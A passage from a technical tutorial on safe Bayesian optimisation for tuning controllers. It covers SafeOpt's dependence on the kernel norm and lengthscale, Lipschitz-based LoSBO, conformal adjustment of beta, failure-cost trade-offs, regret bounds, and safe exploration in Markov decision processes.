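SafeOpt's safety proof applies to a real search only if its assumptions hold for the machine and the software uses the bounds from the proof. Many published searches meet neither condition, and their output doesn't show this. The software can correctly calculate a safe set from its model, report it as certified, and still choose a next trial that drops the pole.

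### The number nobody can measure

SafeOpt certifies settings from the upper bound μ(x) + βσ(x), so safety depends on β being large enough. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, use a modern formula for β that software can evaluate directly. With normal measurement noise of variance τ², it becomes

β = B + √(ln det(I + K/τ²) − 2 ln δ),

where K is the table of kernel values among the tried settings and δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail at any point in the search. The engineer can calculate or choose everything here except B, which must be at least as large as the norm of the constraint function in the kernel's function space.

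This space contains functions built by adding up bumps. Each bump has the shape of the kernel and sits at some setting xᵢ with a weight aᵢ, which can be negative. The squared norm of such a sum is

‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Doubling the function doubles its norm. Steep changes also raise the norm, because they require large bumps of opposite sign that nearly cancel. With a squared exponential kernel and s = 1, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over one lengthscale has a norm of at least 2.3. If the same fall happens over a quarter of a lengthscale, the norm is at least 8.1.

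The norm depends on the whole function, including the part no trial has reached, so measurements can only give a lower bound on it. In the cart-pole tilt model from the previous sections, the three tilts measured at −9, −6 and −4 require a norm of at least 1.2. If the pole then tips to 60° at −2.5, the norm must be at least 19, but the search can only find this larger bound by running a trial that drops the pole.

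Engineering knowledge doesn't provide an upper limit on the norm either. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a machine into such a limit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that SafeOpt-type methods can't currently ensure safety in practice as long as they rely on this limit.

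Choosing a very large B as a precaution can stop the search from learning anything. After the first cart-pole run at −9, a constant β of 2 certifies gains up to −6.0. With δ = 0.05, the formula for β certifies gains up to −7.9 if B is 2, but only up to −8.7 if B is 10.

### What happens with a constant β

Most practitioners therefore set β to a constant. Stenger and colleagues find that most applications use 2 or 3, and Fiedler and colleagues also cite a study that used 4. A constant can work well on a particular machine, but the proof no longer applies. The engineer also can't tune β by trial and error, because the errors would be the unsafe trials that the search has to avoid.

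Fiedler and colleagues first tested how often the band μ ± 2σ contains the true function everywhere. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 points from each. The model had the correct kernel and lengthscale. On average, the function went outside the band in 27% of the data sets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points between runs or functions, so the failures were very unevenly spread. The data reportedly covered only a quarter of the range on which they checked the band, which would explain part of the high failure rate.

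Leaving the band doesn't necessarily cause an unsafe trial, so they also ran complete searches. For each of 100 functions of one parameter, they set a safety limit that made part of the range unsafe, and ran every method 10,000 times with 20 trials per run. All methods received a bound on the function's slope, calculated from the true function and raised by 10%. The version called Real-β-SafeOpt uses the formula for β instead of a constant. In the table, a final performance of 0% means the recommended setting only just meets the limit, and 100% means it is the best possible.

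| Method | Runs that did not get started | Runs with a violation | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

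The paper highlights one function on which SafeOpt with β = 2 broke the limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. That is the worst of the 100 functions, and the average is about one run in 25. The worst case matters because an engineer has one machine and can't know beforehand which kind of function describes it. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate is below the 1% that the method was set to allow, but on the worst function more than one run in eight breaks the limit.

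With B set to the correct norm, 10, there were no violations in a million runs, but nearly a third of the runs didn't get started, presumably because the bounds were too wide to certify any new points as safe. Doubling B raised that share to two thirds. On a real machine, nobody would have known the correct value.

### When the lengthscale is too long

A correct formula for β can't compensate for a wrong lengthscale. If the lengthscale is too long, σ(x) becomes too small at settings far from any trial. The next table uses the same three tilts as before, a noise level of 1° and a limit of 20°. It gives the model's prediction at −2.5, where the pole falls.

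| Lengthscale | Predicted tilt at −2.5 | Upper bound, β = 2 | Certified as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.8° ± 6.2° | 26.2° | no |
| 3 | 15.4° ± 2.9° | 21.1° | no |
| 6 | 16.2° ± 1.7° | 19.7° | yes |

Doubling the lengthscale from 3 to 6 hardly changes the predicted tilt, but it lowers the standard deviation enough that the safe set includes a gain that drops the pole.

The three measured tilts are about 1.4 times as probable under a lengthscale of 6 as under 3, so software that fits the lengthscale would move towards the longer, more dangerous value. The best fit is close to 5, which puts the upper bound at 20.1°, only 0.1° too high for the fall to be certified as safe. The fit favours a long lengthscale because the tilts measured so far rise smoothly. A safe search is designed to avoid the region where the margin changes abruptly, so it collects this kind of data.

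Fiedler and colleagues tested the same error by giving the model a lengthscale four times too long but the correct norm. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, since the worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, but both are about ten times the permitted 1%. A lengthscale five times too short slowed the search. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right lengthscale made almost no difference, so it is more important to get the lengthscale right than to choose correctly between a Matérn and a squared exponential kernel.

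The problem also occurs outside artificial functions. In 2019, Wischnewski and colleagues published a method that lets an autonomous racecar approach its handling limit step by step. Stenger and colleagues write in their review that this study reported safety violations and traced them to wrong model parameters, but they don't say how many there were. They also list it among the studies that used β = 2, fixed parameters and a Matérn kernel with short lengthscales, so these usual precautions were not enough to prevent violations. Fixing the lengthscale stops the software from drifting towards a longer one, but someone still has to choose the value, and Stenger and colleagues point out that it isn't always clear how to do so for an unknown function.

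### Relying on a slope limit and a noise limit

LoSBO, short for "Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation", takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Fiedler and colleagues assume only that g changes by at most L per unit of distance and that the measurement noise never exceeds E. If a trial at x returned the value y, the method certifies every setting x′ that satisfies

y + E + L·d(x, x′) ≤ c.

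This is the slope argument from the previous section, with E added because the true value at x can be as high as y + E. If both assumptions hold, no trial can break the limit, whereas SafeOpt guarantees this only with high probability.

Suppose a cart-pole run at a gain of −4 gives a tilt of 14°, with E = 2° and L = 4° per unit of gain. The rule certifies gains within (20 − 14 − 2)/4 = 1 unit, up to −3. The Gaussian process is still used to choose which certified gain to try, but a wrong lengthscale or a low β now only slows the search. The engineer can even change β during the search. This freedom probably explains why LoSBO also had the best final performance in the table. It used β = 2, which is too low for a safety bound on those functions but good for exploration.

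The safety result in the table deserves less weight than it seems to, because the software calculated L from the true function, and violations are impossible when L and E are correct. The test therefore measures how well LoSBO optimises when its assumptions hold, but not how often an engineer's estimate of L would be wrong. Estimating L from trials on the machine doesn't solve this, because those trials would already have to be safe. Stenger and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis or a simulation, but admit that finding a valid limit is not trivial.

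On the cart-pole, the tilt jumps when the pole falls, so no finite Lipschitz constant L holds there. The noise limit can also fail, since someone bumping the table can add more than 2° to the tilt. But unlike "the norm is below 10", a limit such as "the tilt rises by no more than 4° per unit of gain" has a physical meaning, so an engineer can discuss it with a colleague or check it against a drawing.

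If E equals the largest possible noise, a safe setting close to the limit can return a measurement above that limit and set off the emergency stop. Doubling E prevents these false alarms but shrinks the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues doubled it in their experiments. They have not proved that LoSBO explores everything it could reach, and they suspect that it does not on some unusual functions, although none of their tests produced one. For problems with more parameters, their variant LoS-GP-UCB applies the same rule without a grid. In one dimension, it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. In two, six and ten dimensions, they compared it only with random search. A later study used the Lipschitz rule to tune a car's steering controller.

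### Estimating the norm from data

Another way to repair SafeOpt is to keep the norm but have the software estimate it during the search. *PACSBO* (2024) does this and treats the norm as a local quantity, so it can take larger steps where the function is smooth instead of being as cautious everywhere as the roughest region requires.

A curve fitted to the data tends to have a smaller norm than the real function. In the cart-pole example, the safe trials suggested a norm of 1.2, but accounting for the fall required 19. A useful estimate therefore has to be deliberately too high. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) obtains one with the scenario approach, a statistical technique that draws many random samples and discards some of the extreme ones. It also proves a safety guarantee for the whole search, not only for the norm estimate.

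Estimating B this way is better than guessing it, but the engineer still has to trust the kernel. The estimate also extrapolates from safe trials to untested settings. If a machine behaves smoothly until it suddenly fails, its safe data resemble those from a machine that never fails. For such a machine, a slope limit based on physics or a simulation is more trustworthy than any estimate from the trials alone.

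### Adjusting β to the failures that occur

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) criticises SafeOpt for needing strict assumptions about the constraint. Its method makes the search more cautious after a failure and less cautious after a success, so that the share of failed trials stays below a chosen rate α. The guarantee doesn't require a correct kernel or norm.

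The method keeps a caution level e and updates it after each trial:

e_new = e + η(F − a), with β = Φ⁻¹((1 + e)/2).

F is 1 if the trial broke the constraint and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of adjustment. When calculating β, the software treats values of e below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1. For T planned trials and a starting level e₁,

a = [Tα − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η] / (T − 1).

If failures push e up to 1, β becomes infinite, and the search can try only settings already known to be safe. Successful trials of those settings slowly bring e down again. This limits the failure rate, but only if the search has a safe setting to fall back on.

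The following numbers are for 100 trials with α = 0.1, η = 0.2 and e₁ = 0.95.

| Trials so far | Caution level e | β |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 1.96 |
| 20 successes | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 40 successes | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 40 successes, then a failure | 0.43 | 0.56 |

After 40 trials without a failure, β has dropped to 0.31. Even if the model is correct, a setting at the edge of the safe set then has a 38% chance of breaking the limit. The method targets a failure rate above zero, so it keeps lowering β until failures occur. In effect, the engineer has a failure budget of Tα, here ten failures, with a guarantee that the excursion search described earlier lacks. The formula for a also doesn't allow a budget of zero. If Tα is 1 or less, a can't be positive, so successes never lower the caution level.

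A guarantee on the failure rate suits cases where each failure does limited harm, such as recommending a film that a user dislikes, but not a machine that the first failure would destroy. The guarantee also treats all failures alike and doesn't spread them evenly over the search. In the example, five failures in a row could follow the 40 successes before β becomes infinite.

### Comparing with a treatment nobody gave

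In medicine, "safe" often means "not much worse than the usual treatment". A patient who receives the new treatment doesn't also receive the usual one, so nobody can observe both outcomes. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the conformal method to this case. If higher outcomes are better, a trial succeeds when its outcome is at most ω below what the usual treatment would have achieved.

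Their method estimates the missing outcome from older data. It trains a predictor on one part of the data and measures its errors on the rest. Adding a large enough error to each prediction gives an upper limit that the baseline's true outcome exceeds with a probability of at most ε. The search then compares the new outcome with this pessimistic limit. Because the limit itself can be wrong, the search has to aim for a lower failure rate:

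α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 0.091. Each additional estimated quantity reduces the remaining allowance. With α = 0.05 and four estimates at 0.01 each, only about 0.01 remains.

Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction and on a set of film ratings. In the first test, the search maximised the yield of the reaction. The baseline was random choices from a fixed range of temperature and pH. In the second test, the search recommended less popular films while keeping each rating close to what one of the five most popular films would have received. They set α to 0.1 and repeated each test with ten random seeds.

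The apparent failure rate, measured against the pessimistic limit, stayed below 10% in both tests, and only a few of the apparent failures were real. The rate for ordinary Bayesian optimisation was far above 10%. A version that knew the baseline's true outcome came closer to the permitted rate, so not knowing that outcome made the new method more cautious. With a larger tolerance ω, results improved and the search fell back on the baseline in fewer trials.

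The guarantee depends on the earlier data being representative, or on correcting them if they aren't. In one example, the data come from a hospital with younger patients than the one running the trial. The method can give more weight to the older patients in the data, but only if someone notices the difference. In artificial tests with this kind of shift, the failure rate stayed below the limit when the weights were correct. Ignoring the shift broke the guarantee, especially when the shift occurred early in the search. A poor predictor did less harm, because it only widened the pessimistic bound and made the search fall back on the baseline more often.

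The theorem by Avery and colleagues states the limit as a probability of failure for each trial, but the conformal result behind it limits only the average failure rate over the whole search. A patient treated after 40 successes could therefore face a risk above the limit. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the failure rate is not enough for most high-risk applications, including medicine.

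### A checklist for one machine

Before the search, the engineer should write down every assumption that the safety argument uses, with a number and the reason for it. If there is no reason for an assumption, it is a guess, and the table lists ways to test it. Not every method needs every row; for example, LoSBO doesn't use the lengthscale or the norm for safety.

| Assumption | Check before the first trial | Sign during the search that it is wrong |
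|---|---|---|
| The margin shrinks gradually before a failure | Look for jumps in simulations and old recordings | Two neighbouring settings have very different margins |
| The lengthscale is not too long | Rehearse the search in simulation with half and double the value | A measurement lies well above the predicted upper bound |
| The norm is at most B | Calculate the norm of several simulated margin curves | The norm of the fitted mean exceeds B |
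| The slope is at most L | Vary each parameter in simulation, and add a reserve | Two measurements differ by more than L times their distance plus 2E |
| The noise is at most E | Repeat the starting setting, and consider rare events such as a bump | Two runs at the same setting differ by more than 2E |
| The starting setting is safe | Run it on the real machine, several times | Its margin shrinks as the machine warms up or wears |

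A rehearsal should run the complete software, including the emergency stop, on a simulated machine that differs from the model in ways the engineer considers plausible. If 300 simulated searches produce no failure, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the simulated machine, but a search that fails in simulation should not be run on the real one.

During the search, the software should save its prediction before each trial and compare it with the result. If the model is right, a measurement has a 0.13% chance of being more than three standard deviations above the prediction, where the standard deviation includes the noise. The chance of at least one such measurement in 30 trials is about 4%, so one is a reason to pause, even if the trial stayed within the limit. The engineer can return to a setting with a wide margin, shorten the lengthscale and calculate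 the safe set again. The new calculation has to recheck settings certified earlier, because the original SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set.

Another bad sign is a safe set that grows without new trials near its edge. This usually means that the software has refitted the lengthscale to a larger value and now extrapolates further from old data.

The emergency stop must not share any of these assumptions. It needs its own sensor and its own way of cutting the power or switching to a backup controller, and it must work when the optimisation software has crashed. It also needs time to act, so the search limit should be stricter than the one that triggers the stop. On the cart-pole, the motor can't save the pole beyond about 27°, so the search could use a limit of 17° and the stop could act at 20°. The engineer should trigger the stop on purpose at a safe gain before the first trial,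 and again whenever someone changes the hardware.

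## What failures cost and what avoiding them costs

A search that stays well inside the limit has few failures, but it may never reach the best setting. An engineer deciding how cautious to be has to compare the harm from failures with the value of a better result, and common measures of failure can make that comparison misleading.

### Measuring failures and results

The simplest measure is the number of failures, or their share of all trials. If failed trials return a value of g, the engineer can also add up how far each one exceeded the limit, or record the largest excess. Each of the made-up searches below had 100 cart-pole runs with a tilt limit of 20°.

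| Search | Failures | Sum of excesses | Largest excess | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 99 runs at 15°, one at 60° | 1 | 40° | 40° | 1.4 |
| B: 80 runs at 15°, 20 runs at 21° | 20 | 20° | 1° | 1.4 |
| C: 100 runs at 4° | 0 | 0° | 0° | 3.1 |

Counting failures makes B look twenty times as bad as A, although a 1° excess probably does no harm and a falling pole may break. Summing the excesses makes A look worst, but only twice as bad as B. The largest excess shows the danger in A most clearly, but it would be the same if A had dropped the pole fifty times. C scores perfectly on all three measures because it repeated one safe gain and never looked for a better one.

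Zhou and Ji (2022), in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*, use a total in which successful trials offset failed ones:

V = max(0, Σ (g(xₜ) − c)).

For search A, the 99 successful runs contribute −495° and the fall contributes 40°, so V is zero. This measure suits a radio transmitter with a total energy allowance, because energy saved in one period is available in the next. It doesn't suit a cart-pole, because successful runs can't repair a pole that broke in a fall.

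A crash gives no measurement of how far a constraint was exceeded. Kim and colleagues represent a crash constraint with a function that has the same value for every unsafe setting, so the sum of violations is the number of failures.

The result of a search also needs a measure. Simple regret covers only the final setting, while *cumulative regret* adds up the loss in every trial:

R = Σ (f(xₜ) − f(x*)).

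Stenger and colleagues recommend cumulative regret for tuning a system that is already in production, where every poor trial costs money. Dividing it by the number of trials gives the regret per trial. But a crashed trial returns no cost from which to calculate regret, so someone has to assign one, as with a penalty. If a failed trial does return a cost, it can be lower than the best permitted cost f(x*), in which case breaking the constraint reduces the cumulative regret.

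Counting trials also ignores how long each one takes. In the quadcopter test by Menn and colleagues, the median crashed trial took three times as long as the median successful one. Plotting regret against hours or money spent avoids this problem.

Stenger and colleagues advise reporting medians across repeated searches, because a few extreme results can distort an average. For rare failures, however, the share of searches with at least one failure is more informative than the median. When Fiedler and colleagues tested SafeOpt with β = 2, about one search in 25 broke the limit, so the median number of failures was zero.

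### Seven methods on three test functions

Marco and colleagues compared their GPCR-based search with six other methods on functions of two, six and ten parameters. With every parameter scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a trial succeeded if

g(x) = sin(2πx₁) × sin(2πx₂) × … × sin(2πx_D) ≤ 0,

where D is the number of parameters. Each sine changes sign halfway along its range. The rule therefore cuts the space into 2ᴰ equal blocks and makes half of them fail, in a chessboard pattern. Every search had 100 trials and began at a random setting that worked. They ran each method 100 times.

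Three of the methods used ordinary expected improvement and recorded a made-up function value for every crash. This was an upper bound on the function, the value from the first trial, or the worst value so far (floor padding). The table gives the average share of successful trials, with the standard deviation between searches in brackets.

| Method | 2 parameters | 6 parameters | 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
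| Penalty: upper bound | 70% (5) | 65% (7) | 53% (6) |
| Penalty: first trial's cost | 70% (6) | 64% (8) | 50% (5) |
| Penalty: worst cost so far | 69% (6) | 64% (7) | 51% (5) |
| GPCR-based search | 79% (13) | 69% (5) | 78% (8) |
| PIBU | 96% (1) | 81% (2) | 86% (1) |
| Weighted expected improvement | 75% (5) | 48% (16) | 93% (8) |
| SafeOpt | 100% (0) | – | – |

SafeOpt has results only for two parameters because it scales poorly to more.

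Uniform random sampling would succeed in about 50% of trials on all three functions. With ten parameters, the penalties barely improved on that rate. 100 trials can reach at most a tenth of the 1,024 blocks, so most blocks never receive a penalty. With two parameters there are only four blocks, and a search can soon sample all of them.

The GPCR-based search had fewer failures than the penalty methods on every function, and its average regret was lower. Its success rate was about 5 percentage points higher with six parameters and at least 25 points higher with ten. These averages are precise because each covers 100 searches, but an engineer runs only one search, and its result may differ from the average. With two parameters, the success rate had a standard deviation of 13 points, so roughly one GPCR-based search in six would have a success rate below 66% if the rates are normally distributed.

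PIBU and SafeOpt avoided more failures by staying close to the start, and SafeOpt never left its starting region. As a result, PIBU ended with higher regret than the GPCR-based search when there were two or six parameters, but similar regret when there were ten.

Weighted expected improvement had the true threshold and the value of g after every failure, neither of which was available to the GPCR-based search. It reached a lower regret than the GPCR-based search with two and ten parameters, but not with six, where more than half of its trials failed. Better information about the constraint therefore doesn't guarantee fewer failures if the acquisition function still selects points with a high risk of failure.

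### When fewer failures justify a worse result

In the two-parameter test, 100 trials included no failures with SafeOpt, about 4 with PIBU, 21 with the GPCR-based search and 30 with a penalty. If each failure costs as much as k extra trials, a search with F failures costs the equivalent of

100 + kF

trials. For k = 1, the totals are 100, 104, 121 and 130. For k = 10, they are 100, 140, 310 and 400. SafeOpt comes out cheapest at any positive k, but so would a search that repeats one safe setting, because the formula leaves out the quality of the result.

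Suppose that the GPCR-based search finds the best controller of the four, and that the engineer would give up 20 trials to have it instead of the penalised search's controller, 50 instead of PIBU's and 100 instead of SafeOpt's. These values are made up, since the real ones depend on what a better controller is worth in a particular job. The last three columns give the total cost, in trials, for different values of k. The last column represents a broken machine that costs as much as 1,000 trials.

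| Method | Failures | Shortfall | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 | **200** |
| PIBU | 4 | 50 | 154 | **190** | 4,150 |
| GPCR-based search | 21 | 0 | **121** | 310 | 21,100 |
| Penalty | 30 | 20 | 150 | 420 | 30,120 |

The GPCR-based search has the lowest total loss when a failure counts as less than about three trials. PIBU has the lowest from there up to 12.5 trials, and SafeOpt above that. The break-even point between two methods is the difference in their shortfalls divided by the difference in their numbers of failures, which is 50/17 ≈ 2.9 for PIBU and the GPCR-based search. If a better controller were worth twice as much, both break-even points would double.

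The GPCR-based search is always better than the penalised search here, because it has fewer failures and a better result. But a penalty needs no second model and no sensor for the margin.

In the earlier cart-pole example, a fall took up 5.8 minutes on average, allowing for a 2% chance of breaking a part. With half-minute trials, k is about 12, so PIBU would take as much time as 196 trials and SafeOpt as much as 200. These averages are nearly equal, but the chance of at least one breakage is zero with SafeOpt, 8% with PIBU, 35% with the GPCR-based search and 45% with a penalty. An engineer with a single machine and a deadline would probably choose SafeOpt.

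The calculation assumes that every search runs all its trials. If the engineer instead has a fixed budget that covers 100 trials without failures, k is 10 and each method's failure rate stays constant during the search, SafeOpt can run all 100 trials, PIBU about 71, the GPCR-based search 32 and the penalised search 25. Comparing methods after equal numbers of trials therefore favours those that fail often.

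### The cost of getting close to the limit

SafeOpt's shortfall in that example comes from better regions that it can't reach. Safety also has a price inside the reachable region, because a setting near the limit takes many trials to certify. Suppose that the true value of g at a setting is ε below the limit and the measurement noise is τ. After n repeats, the model's standard deviation there is roughly τ/√n, so the upper bound falls below the limit once

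n ≥ (βτ/ε)².

With β = 2 and τ = 1°, certifying a gain takes about 4 trials if its tilt is 1° below the limit, 16 if it is 0.5° below, and 400 if it is 0.1° below.

This matters because the best setting is often right at the limit. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues found this in all the real-world benchmark problems they analysed in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (2024). For example, the lightest aircraft wing would break if the designer removed any more material. Benchmarks may exaggerate the pattern, since a constraint that doesn't affect the optimum makes a poor test problem. Tian and colleagues also note that when users impose a limit themselves, the optimum may lie well inside it.

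BE-CBO searches near the border between settings that succeed and settings that fail. It trains several neural networks on success and failure labels, averages their predictions, and considers only settings whose predicted success probability lies between a lower and an upper bound. The BE-CBO paper describes safe methods as less effective at finding the optimum. That objection is reasonable when a failed design wastes one simulation, but it carries less weight when a failure could break a machine.

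The same trade-off appears in the theory of *bandit* problems, where every trial's result counts and not only the final recommendation. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, derived the first bound showing that the regret per trial of a safe Gaussian-process search tends to zero. Their method, SGP-UCB, begins with T′ random trials from a set of known safe settings. It then picks the setting with the best optimistic prediction among those it can certify. With high probability, the cumulative regret after T trials is at most

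B T′ + √(C₁ T β² γ_T).

B bounds the difference in objective between any two settings, C₁ depends on the noise, and γ_T is the most information that T trials can provide. The second term is the usual bound for a search without constraints, and the first is what the initial safe phase adds to it.

For the squared exponential kernel, the theory requires a first phase of at least

T′ = 16τ²β² / (λε²),

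where λ is a number below 1 that depends on how much the starting set reveals about the constraint. Here, ε is the margin of the setting that serves as the benchmark for regret. The bound compares the search with the best setting at least ε inside the limit, not with an optimum on the limit itself. Halving ε makes the first phase four times as long.

With the values from Amani and colleagues' simulations (τ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and β² ≈ 46), the formula gives more than 70,000 trials, whereas the simulations had 500. They acknowledge that the constants are loose, and they ended the first phase once the safe set had not grown for at least 20 trials, or after 100 trials at the latest.

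The tests of SGP-UCB used sets of 100 settings with two parameters, with 30 repeats. Without the first phase, regret grew almost in proportion to the number of trials because the safe set never expanded properly, so the early trials were worthwhile. With a large starting set of known safe settings, SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt and StageOpt. With a medium-sized one, StageOpt did better on average, and with a small one SGP-UCB did poorly. Few engineers have a large starting set. If we ignore an unknown constant, the theory requires about 160 known safe settings in this test, but the test had only 100 settings in total.

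For a linear cost and a linear constraint, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019) show in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* that their method's regret over T trials grows roughly as √T if the best safe setting has a known margin to the limit. If that setting lies on the limit, their bound grows as T^(2/3). For 10,000 trials, these expressions are 100 and 464, ignoring constants and logarithms.

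A rough calculation explains the power of 2/3. After T′ exploratory trials, the remaining error in the estimated limit is proportional to 1/√T′. If the optimum is on the limit, every later trial has to stay about that far from the limit, for a total loss of roughly T/√T′. The sum T′ + T/√T′ is smallest when T′ = (T/2)^(2/3), so both parts grow as T^(2/3). If there is a margin between the optimum and the limit, the error only has to be smaller than that margin, so a much shorter first phase is enough.

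These are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so they don't prove that a better method is impossible. Khezeli and Bitar (2019), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, obtain a bound proportional to √T log T while keeping every trial safe with high probability. In their problem, a trial is safe if its expected reward is above a threshold, so the best setting also has the widest safety margin. This probably explains why their bound avoids the slower rate. The original SafeOpt problem has the same helpful structure, because its objective and constraint are the same quantity.

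Zhou and Ji avoid the initial safe phase by allowing failures. Their method chooses the setting with the lowest estimate of f(x) + φ(g(x) − c), where φ is a penalty weight on violations. The weight rises when the model's estimate of g(x) at the chosen setting is above the limit c and falls when it is below. The search needs no safe starting point or certified set. A stricter version of the weight update can bring V down to zero but increases regret. Individual trials can still fail when V is zero, because successes offset failures in the total.

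### How far these results carry over to real machines

Real machines differ from Marco and colleagues' chessboard functions in several ways. The chessboard has many separate working regions, which puts methods that expand from a safe start at a disadvantage. If a machine's working gains form one connected region, SafeOpt and PIBU may lose little by staying in it. Half of the chessboard fails, while in Stenger and Abel's seven simulated tuning problems with crashes, the estimated share that fails ranged from 7% to 52%. The chessboard's objective is also unrelated to its constraint, whereas on a machine the objective often keeps improving until the trial fails.

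In the ten-parameter test, the constraint g is a product of ten sines, which is almost zero nearly everywhere and has an average absolute value of 0.011. Marco and colleagues report that their threshold estimates were off by about 0.1, or 5% of the constraint's range. That error is larger than almost every value of g in this test. The GPCR-based search may therefore have reached 78% there mainly by staying near earlier successes rather than by locating the threshold.

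The GPCR-based search had fewer failures than searches with a fixed or adaptive penalty on all three functions, so this is the finding most likely to hold on other problems. Other searches that model the constraint don't always fail less often than the penalty searches. With six parameters, weighted expected improvement failed more often. The exact percentages will probably differ on other problems.

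Hardware experiments can't yet settle the matter. Stenger and colleagues warn against basing claims about control and robotics on synthetic functions alone, but they also find that studies often evaluate a method on a single machine. Studies on laboratory demonstrators mainly show that a new method works in principle.

Comparing failure rates also takes more trials than most laboratories can run. An experiment needs about 55 independent trials per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 4% and 21% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 360 per method to have the same chance of detecting the difference between 21% and 30%. Trials within one search depend on each other, so the real numbers are probably higher. Menn and colleagues had 20 trials per method in each of their pendulum comparisons.

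Simulations of real control tasks are a practical compromise. Stenger and colleagues provide a public collection, TuneControl, with 34 variants of a cart-pole and a system of connected tanks. In their example, they compare three acquisition functions on a cart-pole over 20 searches each and find no significant difference in final cost. They don't compare failure rates, although they suggest also counting constraint violations when a problem has constraints.

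An engineer choosing between two methods can run both on a rough simulation of the machine from the same starting settings. It is best to decide beforehand what a failure costs and what a better result is worth. The break-even calculation can then use failure counts from a system that resembles the real one.

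## How safe exploration differs in reinforcement learning

In all the searches described so far, every trial starts from the same position. If the pole falls without breaking, someone sets it upright before the next gain is tried. Reinforcement learning has no such reset between decisions. The *agent*, the program that controls the machine, chooses one action after another, and each action changes the state in which it chooses the next.

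Stenger and colleagues point out that tuning a controller by Bayesian optimisation is a special case of reinforcement learning, which searches for a good *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state. On the cart-pole, the controller is the policy, the motor commands are the actions, and the gain x is the only part of the policy the search can change. Each 30-second run counts as one trial and has a single cost. Because the controller already responds to the pole's movement, the optimiser only has to find the best fixed value of x.

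*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration among five practical research problems. In its example, a cleaning robot may try different ways of mopping but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

### Safe states with no safe way out

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule that gives the next state or its probability, and a reward or cost for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

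Turchetta et al. describe the difference from Bayesian optimisation in terms of graphs. In Bayesian optimisation, every setting is connected to every other, so the search can jump between any two. In an MDP, the agent can only move along the connections that its actions provide, so a state can be dangerous even though it satisfies the constraint. For example, a rover can stand safely at the bottom of a crater but be unable to leave because the walls are too steep to climb.

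Before entering a state, a safe agent must therefore check that the state satisfies the constraint, that it can reach the state through safe states, and that it can return from it through safe states. Kim and colleagues call the last two conditions reachability and returnability, which together make up *ergodicity* in the sense used in safe reinforcement learning. They define a state as unsafe if it violates either the constraint or ergodicity.

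The made-up example below has four states. A rover may not stand on ground steeper than 25°, and it can drive down a ledge from the camp into a hollow but not back up.

| State | Upper bound on the slope | Possible moves | Within the limit? | Safe way back to camp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp (start) | 3° | ridge, hollow | yes | already there |
| Ridge | 14° | camp | yes | yes |
| Hollow | 6° | scree | yes | no |
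| Scree | 40° | camp | no | yes |

The hollow is the flattest place the rover has not visited, and a method that checks only the constraint, such as SafeOpt, would classify it as safe. But the only way out leads over the scree, where the slope may be 40°, so a rover in the hollow has to stay there permanently or risk an accident.

Suppose measurements on the ridge lower the upper bound for the scree to 20°. The rover may then enter the hollow, although it has learned nothing new about the hollow. Whether a state is safe to enter depends on what the agent knows about all the states on the way back.

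### SafeMDP on Martian terrain

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, added these conditions to SafeOpt. Their method, SafeMDP, models the constraint g(s) with a Gaussian process over states instead of controller settings. Each round works as follows:

1. Calculate bounds on g(s) for every state, as in SafeOpt.
2. Starting from the states that the agent may already visit, use SafeOpt's limit on the slope of g to classify further states as within the limit.
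3. Of these states, admit those that the agent can reach in one move from a state admitted earlier, and from which it can return to the earlier set without leaving the states classified in step 2.
4. Among the admitted states that could enlarge the safe set, choose the most uncertain one.
5. Travel there by the shortest safe path, measure g, and update the model.

In the four-state example, step 3 excludes the hollow until step 2 has accepted the scree. The hollow then joins the set in the same round, and the scree joins in the next because it is one move further away.

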